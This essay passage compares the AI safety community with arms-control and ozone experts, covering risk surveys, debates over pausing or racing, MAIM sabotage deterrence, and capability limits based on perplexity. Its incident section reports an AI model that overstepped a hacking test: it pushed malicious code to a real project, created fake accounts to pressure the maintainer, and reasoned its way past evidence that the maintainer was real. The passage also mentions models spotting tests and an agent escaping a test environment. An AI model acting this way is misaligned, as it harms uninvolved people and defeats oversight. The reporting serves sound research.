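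The two groups also differed in what they counted. Litfin found that after 1987, negotiators compared proposals by how much chlorine each would leave in the stratosphere, because experts agreed more on chlorine levels than on the resulting ozone loss. Chlorine was a good measure of the danger because it was the main cause of the damage. The number of launchers, which arms negotiators counted in 1972, was a much poorer one.

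Finally, whether they expected an ozone loss of 2 per cent or 16 per cent, most of the chemists would have agreed that lower emissions meant less damage, even if they disagreed about what that was worth. Some had opposed regulation early on. Richard Scorer of Imperial College London toured the United States in 1975 for a chemical industry group and called the theory "pompous claptrap". The Academy's 1976 panel advised waiting up to two years before regulating. But a government that didn't know whom to believe could order a moderate cut, then a deeper one if the evidence pointed to greater damage. The arms controllers could not offer such a safe first step, because they disagreed even about whether fewer missiles would be safer.

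## What AI safety researchers agree on and what they dispute

Unlike the ozone chemists, AI safety researchers have no first step that nearly all of them consider safe. Many share a theory of how advanced AI could go wrong. But some think a careful company reduces the danger by staying at the front of the field, while others think such a company is a large part of the danger. So how well they meet Haas's four criteria depends a lot on whether the question is about AI systems or the people building them.

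### What they value

AI safety researchers want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and they think other AI researchers should worry about it too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), safety researchers, academics and engineers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 4.71 on the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The other two groups averaged 3.95 and 3.71, so they also tended to agree, though less strongly.

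AI safety researchers don't all mean the same thing by a catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Several said their estimate depended on what disempowerment meant. One would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of their values. Another doubted that most people control much of their lives even now.

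A harder moral problem is how much risk anyone may take with other people's lives. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. He has no confident answer, and is sure only that a company that does this must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. Arms controllers faced a similar moral problem over holding whole populations hostage.

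Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues worried in their 2024 ethnography that the field's close networks would make everyone think alike. Those networks still exist. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But despite this shared background, some prominent people in the AI safety community had openly broken with the company by November 2026.

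### How AI could get out of control

MIRI has published one of the starkest versions of the theory. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue in four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, will very probably pursue goals.
3. Its goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
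4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

They conclude that if researchers build such a system with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

Two researchers can share the theory and think every step likely, yet one can be much less alarmed than the other. If a researcher gives each of the four steps a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 81 per cent. At 80 per cent a step it is about 41 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is about 13 per cent.

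The 59 leaders disagreed about as widely. Their median estimate was 25 per cent, the middle half of their answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the lowest and highest were 5 and 95 per cent. The field as a whole probably disagrees more than this, since people who think the risk is tiny seldom make it their career and, according to critics, the organisers had invited mostly people with one outlook.

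AI researchers in general are less worried. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, 1,321 answered a similar question with no deadline. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, which implies that a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. The people in that audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their answers mainly show how much survey results depend on who is asked.

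The strongest evidence that safety researchers have causal beliefs of their own is how much their views on AI risk differ from those of academics and engineers. On the 2025 survey's question about whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and engineers 3.57. Adler saw this kind of relative coherence in the arms controllers, who disagreed with outsiders more than with one another. However, the averages don't show how much the safety researchers differed among themselves.

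Attempts to state a common view have not put a number on the likelihood of losing control of AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this likelihood as "particularly contested" compared with other risks, partly because the evidence is hard to interpret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats that experts had not agreed on the likelihood, although they broadly agreed that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing a loss of control.

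A government can still act when experts' estimates vary widely. If ministers would restrict AI development when the chance of catastrophe was above 10 per cent, researchers who estimated 14 and 50 per cent would be giving them the same advice. The spread becomes a problem when estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, as they do among AI researchers in general.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned a broader sample of 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic precautions. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths, so a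 very expensive cyberattack would have qualified. The experts also saw one another's answers between rounds. The answers were anonymous to reduce the pressure to conform, but the method is still meant to bring their views closer together.

### How soon

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three beliefs that many people in AI safety have come to share: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams points out that each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. The chemists also disagreed mostly about speed and scale, but by much less.

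The 59 leaders also estimated the year by which there would be an even chance that AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

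The leaders were asked about physical work as well as office work, and several said that this made their dates later. Still, this dispute is healthier than most of the nuclear strategists' disputes because it involves dated forecasts. By 2030 everyone should be able to see whether the earliest forecasts were right, although a government that waits until then may have lost whatever time it had to act.

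### An incident that researchers could replay

Arms controllers were weakest at agreeing on standards of evidence. AI safety researchers are better placed to agree on them, because they can sometimes rerun a failure under changed conditions.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could hack computer systems. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses for its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press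 the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that no real-world harm resulted.

The model's reasoning had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. A model on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

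After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they then added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked where their own answers described the attack as harmful, though for some of them this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

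Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's bad inferences were one-sided. All 15 types of clearly invalid justification they identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the task continue. For example, Mythos 5 often took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Honest mistakes should have gone away as the evidence mounted, and some should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

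They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
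| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because it mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attempted the attack.

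Rathjens and Wohlstetter had no evidence of this kind. The two sides here also cooperated much better than those in the Operations Research Society's inquiry into Safeguard. AISI and Anthropic agreed on terms for sharing full transcripts, published separate analyses, and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access for a third review.

### What the replay leaves open

The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to recognise that they were in a test of their alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5's reasoning raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting a test. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated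 in 89 per cent of its runs, so it might have attacked less often on a real network.

Claims about how models behave can be tested, much as claims about ozone chemistry were. But unlike atmospheric chlorine, models may behave differently when researchers measure them, so the tests may become less informative as models improve. The study is also limited because it covers only hacking challenges, relies heavily on the models' own written reasoning, and offers only guesses about what in their training caused the behaviour.

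Nobody can test a superintelligence, since nobody has built one. Safety researchers largely have to judge how far evidence about existing models applies to much stronger ones, and they have no agreed way to do so. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve, whereas neither side of the Safeguard debate could offer to do the same for Soviet missiles.

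### What rivals will do

Some of the most important claims in AI safety are about how people behave. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave "competitive dynamics" the same average severity as "dangerous capabilities", 3.49 out of 5. Researchers can study dangerous capabilities in a laboratory, but the danger from competition depends on what companies and governments expect of one another.

Anthropic defends its strategy largely with a claim of this sort. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. Whether that works depends on whether rivals copy its caution or speed up.

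Suppose a careful company puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if it leads the field, 20 per cent if a careless rival leads, and 2 per cent if both stop. If the company is certain that the rival will carry on, it should stay in the race, because 10 per cent is better than 20. If there is a chance q that the rival would stop too, the risk after stopping is 2q + 20(1 − q) per cent, which is below 10 per cent when q is more than about 0.56. If racing makes the careful company cut corners, raising the risk when it leads to 15 per cent, stopping is better when q is more than about 0.28.

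The company can't measure q by experimenting on an AI model, because q depends partly on what the rival thinks the company will do. A public promise or a treaty could change it. If every company believes that the others will never stop, none will stop, and the belief will look correct. Adler noticed the same thing about nuclear strategy.

Even before the recent cybersecurity incidents, many officials who care about national advantage seemed to doubt that leading in AI justified the risk. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. But one respondent still expected safety to "occupy a back seat" to rapid development.

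### Stopping, going on with conditions, and staying ahead

The arms controllers met Haas's last criterion, a common policy enterprise, because they could agree on measures for the next few years. AI safety researchers find this harder. Some want governments to pause or ban the development of much more powerful AI. Others would let companies continue if they meet safety conditions or agree to limits on their systems' capabilities. There is also a case for keeping a particular country or company in front. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case part of the company's public position in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025).

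Many disputes in the field resemble the arms controllers' quarrels over force levels. The 59 leaders disagreed, for example, about where to put more effort. Forty-three wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on preventing AI itself from taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Both groups wanted to prevent both outcomes. A researcher can lose an argument like this and keep working with the winners, much as Wiesner could when McNamara built more missiles than Wiesner wanted.

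The dispute over staying ahead looks more like the split between the arms controllers and believers in superiority such as Nitze. People who favour a national lead in AI think the main danger is a less careful rival getting ahead, while those who favour a pause worry most about the attempt to stay ahead. More evidence about AI models won't settle this dispute, because it depends on what the rival wants and fears.

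Anthropic's place in this dispute is a lot like Wohlstetter's. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it belongs to the AI safety community if membership depends on what people think could go wrong. But anyone who favours a pause has good reason to exclude it if membership depends on the policy someone works for.

Supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons were mostly outside the arms control group, and the arms controllers defined themselves partly in opposition to them. In AI safety, by contrast, the founders and leaders include people who want to stop building superintelligence. The field therefore includes something like both ends of the nuclear debate, and a policy acceptable to everyone in it would have to accommodate a much wider range of opinion than arms control policy did.

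### The statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced that it had joined "a rare coalition" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. As evidence that Anthropic had weakened its pledges, the organisers cited its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

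The next day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the "most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was describing only people he knew, and nobody seems to have polled safety researchers on the question. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

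The list of signers, though impressive, is poor evidence of an epistemic community. It includes Soares, who leads an institute that expects extinction if companies carry on as they are, and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. It also includes Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Many of the others are mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers who don't work on AI safety. Five days later another signer, the psychologist Steven Pinker, published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom (Pinker, 2026).

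The arms controllers shared a programme, though they disagreed about where it should eventually lead. The signers agree about a company, but their statement contains no proposal for what it or a government should do instead. Such a coalition could still be effective. The senators who voted against Safeguard and the residents who protested near the missile sites had many different reasons, but they all opposed the same weapon, and a vote could stop it.

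### People who share the policy but not the theory

Kapoor and colleagues are hard to classify for the opposite reason to Anthropic. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued against treating it as something like a separate species.

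Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share the worldview of its chief executives. They say both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society, so the critics concentrate on slowing it down and neglect everything else. This is a fair criticism of someone whose only plan is a pause, but it is weaker against someone who wants a pause to make time for the institutional changes that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time.

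Their causal beliefs are further from MIRI's than Anthropic's are. Yet a safety researcher could easily support most of what they want to do. They want better measurements of whether AI can improve itself, reform of public institutions, and a range of defences that put as much weight on making society resilient as on making models behave. The arms controllers' coalition worked because sceptics and gradualists could back the same measures for different reasons. An AI coalition might have to include people who don't believe in the central danger at all.

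### Earlier verdicts on the comparison

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, drew on nuclear history in his 2019 article *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* He thought organised experts could help bring about arms control agreements for military AI, and he saw the ABM Treaty as an encouraging example. Belfield was more optimistic than the sceptics of the time that AI experts were united enough to do the same.

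Belfield used five conditions, from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which an expert community is likely to persuade a government: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; they have good data, in a field whose existing norms fit their aims; they get involved early, while the decisions are still technical; and they are credible and more united than their competitors. In 2020 he thought all five favoured the AI community, although he expected the subject to become less new and more political, and he wasn't sure the community would stay united.

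He was largely right on both counts. The data have improved, as he predicted, and AISI's replay is the kind of evidence that was scarce in 2020. The subject is also far more prominent. But the early, technical phase has mostly passed, and the condition he was least sure about now looks the weakest. His community was also much broader than AI safety, and some of its successes came from protests against military contracts, in which employees could agree on a demand without agreeing about superintelligence.

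Belfield also thought that AI researchers had power because companies needed them and they could threaten to leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026 and made headlines around the world, but two months later the company had more than 5,000 employees and began trading at a value of over $1 trillion. Anthropic's founders had set out to build AI more safely than others. Some arms controllers had designed weapons or advised the firms that made them, but they had not founded weapons companies with a similar aim.

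## Proposals for an AI counterpart to strategic stability

The idea of strategic stability described a danger that both superpowers faced, suggested which weapons to limit, and gave hawks and doves reasons to back the same measures. AI safety has no established idea that does all of this. In the nuclear literature that Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 with the successful Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body's control, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some understanding of "AI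 stability".

Recent proposals offer three candidates: a threat of mutual sabotage, agreed limits on how capable AI may become, and outright prohibitions.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

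They argue that a government would fear a rival close to building superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, other states have a reason to stop the project in either case. They could begin by covertly sabotaging training runs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the more drastic options as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on the chips and power supplies used for training. If every government expects this response, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

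The argument for MAIM is partly a forecast of what governments will do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, repeat the claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If that is right, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful work is to make the threats less dangerous. Evidence that MAIM would be risky is not enough to show that governments would do anything else.

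MAIM is also meant to slow AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as an alternative to a race to build AI with human-level abilities, because under MAIM each side holds the other back.

### How it compares with second-strike deterrence

| | Second-strike deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Try to build superintelligence alone |
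| How its rival finds out | Warheads explode | Spies and analysts judge secret research |
| When the rival responds | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Delays or wrecks the project |
| What has to stay safe | Weapons for retaliation | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | Data centres |

The difference in timing seems the most serious. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait until it is certain of an attack, but a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival has superintelligence, because by then sabotage may be impossible. This makes MAIM more like a first strike than a second strike.

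Under MAIM, data centres take the place of cities as hostages, so a company that makes its data centres hard to attack weakens deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Many AI safety researchers, however, want companies to improve their security so that nobody can steal a dangerous model, and much of that security would also keep out saboteurs.

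### Visibility, thresholds and acting early

Deterrence by sabotage depends on telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the projects an intelligence service assesses is close to superintelligence, and that the service flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 assessments, it will flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false. Nuclear warning systems had false alarms too, but a country with a secure second-strike force could ignore a doubtful alarm.

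The MAIM proposal calls for making AI infrastructure more transparent. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspections or disclosure could reveal more about them. But the same chips can run existing models for customers or train a stronger one, so a government would need to know what the chips were running, which is much harder to see from outside.

Another problem is where to draw the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes deterrence as a clearly communicated red line backed by a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it, and finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where everyone knew that an attack would bring retaliation. AI usually improves in steps, and a government may think no single step is worth a war.

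The Center for AI Safety lists clear escalation protocols among the conditions for a stable regime. These could help each side know which act would bring which response. However, if two governments could agree on what counted as a forbidden project, they would be a good part of the way to banning such projects by treaty and might not need to threaten each other's data centres.

The incentive to act early is harder to remove. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's success would do ten times as much harm as the conflict that sabotage might cause. Sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working now. If the government waits a year, it will learn for certain whether the project is dangerous and will still have time to act. If sabotage will be just as likely to work then, the government should wait, however worried it is. But if the rival's defences are improving and the chance will drop to 40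 per cent, the government should attack now if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the project is dangerous, so it could have reason to attack a project that is probably harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the impulse to sabotage needs stabilising measures. One measure in the original proposal is to build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war. This would probably reduce the harm from a strike, but it would also make a strike easier to order.

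Hatz thinks nuclear theory is useful for AI partly because it supplies a language for strategic problems, such as the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That language does help show where the two cases differ. But "mutual assured" suggests that a country can safely wait, which is true under nuclear deterrence but not under MAIM.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. On November 30, 2026 Altman and Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider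 it imperative to build smarter AI, so they want to control its pace and have not asked for a permanent ban.

According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This argument could appeal to people who disagree about how hard it is to give AI the right goals, because it doesn't depend on whether alignment succeeds.

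They propose that the limits loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Nuclear power regulators use a similar rule, which some works in Hatz's review call "affirmative safety": the developer must show that a risk is below an agreed level, rather than wait for someone else to show that it is too high.

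The proposal to limit AI capability leaves the most difficult choices open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does specify that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". A company that expects to fall behind competitors by pausing alone has an obvious reason to want common rules.

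### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

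Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss. In the example, the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman's article. He argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text. Companies then use other methods to harness it. He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects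 models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested. Developers would therefore agree not to pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the methods that read a model's written reasoning.

Researchers outside OpenAI welcomed at least the disclosure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. The measure may show that a model is stronger than the last one, but not what it can do.

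### What to count

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks the industry must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He mainly objects that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for solving problems or behaving well.

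According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should mean it was stronger, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

An agreement to limit only pretraining would make a mistake very similar to that of the Interim Agreement, which counted missile launchers but not warheads. Companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make AI more dangerous, because reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models the wrong behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

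In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how fast AI would improve under a limit on perplexity. He studied 19 reasoning models with published weights. On an index of general ability, models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models as a group. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, and companies facing a limit might find other improvements faster than they did when they could also improve pretraining.

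Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training at almost no cost to worsen the score without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

Even honest companies would have to agree on how to measure perplexity. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the correct word a 1/4 chance. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If it is two tokens, each given a 1/2 chance, the perplexity is 2, though both models predicted the word equally well. Comparing perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Several OpenAI employees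 replied that this was easy to correct for. They are right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that someone acting in good faith should not leave the other side to explain why a rule is unfair.

In the missile talks, the Americans preferred to count launchers, which suited their lead in multiple warheads. There is no similar evidence that Pachocki or Kaplan chose his position for commercial advantage, and both published figures that could help competitors. Their disagreement is also narrower than the one over missiles, since Kaplan would still track loss, along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

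Other researchers would rather limit AI research than the models themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log what they use their chips for. In their example, a company reduces the share of its computing power used for making AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. This would also slow the discovery of better methods, which companies could keep accumulating if only their models were limited.

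Someone then has to decide which research makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much research than too little. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but that would also discourage safety research. Arms controllers had similar trouble with research on missile defence, and the ABM Treaty left much of it unrestricted.

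### Red lines

A red line forbids something outright, regardless of whether a company or government can show that it has adequate safeguards. The ABM Treaty's ban on a nationwide missile defence was a red line. An AI red line might forbid an activity, such as letting a system improve itself without human oversight, or cap the computing power anyone may use.

Keep the Future Human gives an example with limits of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ calculations a second for running one. A computer working continuously at the second limit would take almost four months to reach the first. In the example, the US government begins by asking companies that operate in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any training that might exceed the training limit.

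Counting computing power is a problem here too. Under the proposed rules, the total for a small model trained on a larger one's output has to include the computing power used to train the larger one. Otherwise a company could hide most of the work in the larger model. But trials that people looked at and discarded don't count, so a company might be able to run far more experiments than the ceiling seems to allow, as long as it kept only one result.

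A fixed ceiling on computing power also allows stronger models as methods improve. If the computing power needed for the same result fell to a third each year, after three years the ceiling would allow a model that would once have needed 27 times the limit. One METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure partly for this reason. A rule against self-improvement wouldn't have this weakness, because it forbids the danger itself, but inspectors would find it much harder to check.

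People can support a prohibition without agreeing on why superintelligence is dangerous. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment might still fear a war over AI, or a government using it to take permanent power. However, supporters with different fears might accept quite different exceptions, and a prohibition is less useful for choosing between specific systems than the arms controllers' theory was.

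### What an inspector could measure

Missile inspectors could examine physical objects. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts developed equipment that told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Trained people on either side could check these measurements against an objective standard.

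Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. Some researchers study the internal workings of AI models, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

Their contrast is right about AI behaviour, but it makes the nuclear case look a little easier than it was. A neutron detector could identify a banned missile, but it couldn't show whether Soviet leaders were planning to attack. Negotiators had already chosen to limit objects they could check instead of trying to measure the danger directly. Negotiators could do something similar for AI by limiting chips, electricity or computing power, although these limits would be somewhat less directly connected to the danger. Baker (2023), whose work Hatz reviewed, thinks this could make checking AI agreements about as manageable as checking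 nuclear ones, if governments prepare the technical methods early enough.

Dean and Larsen think that their basic system of logs would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6 per cent even when companies tried to evade it. That would be good enough for many agreements, if it works in practice. But chips don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it without repeating the training. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, which has no close equivalent in nuclear weapons.

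### Support across camps

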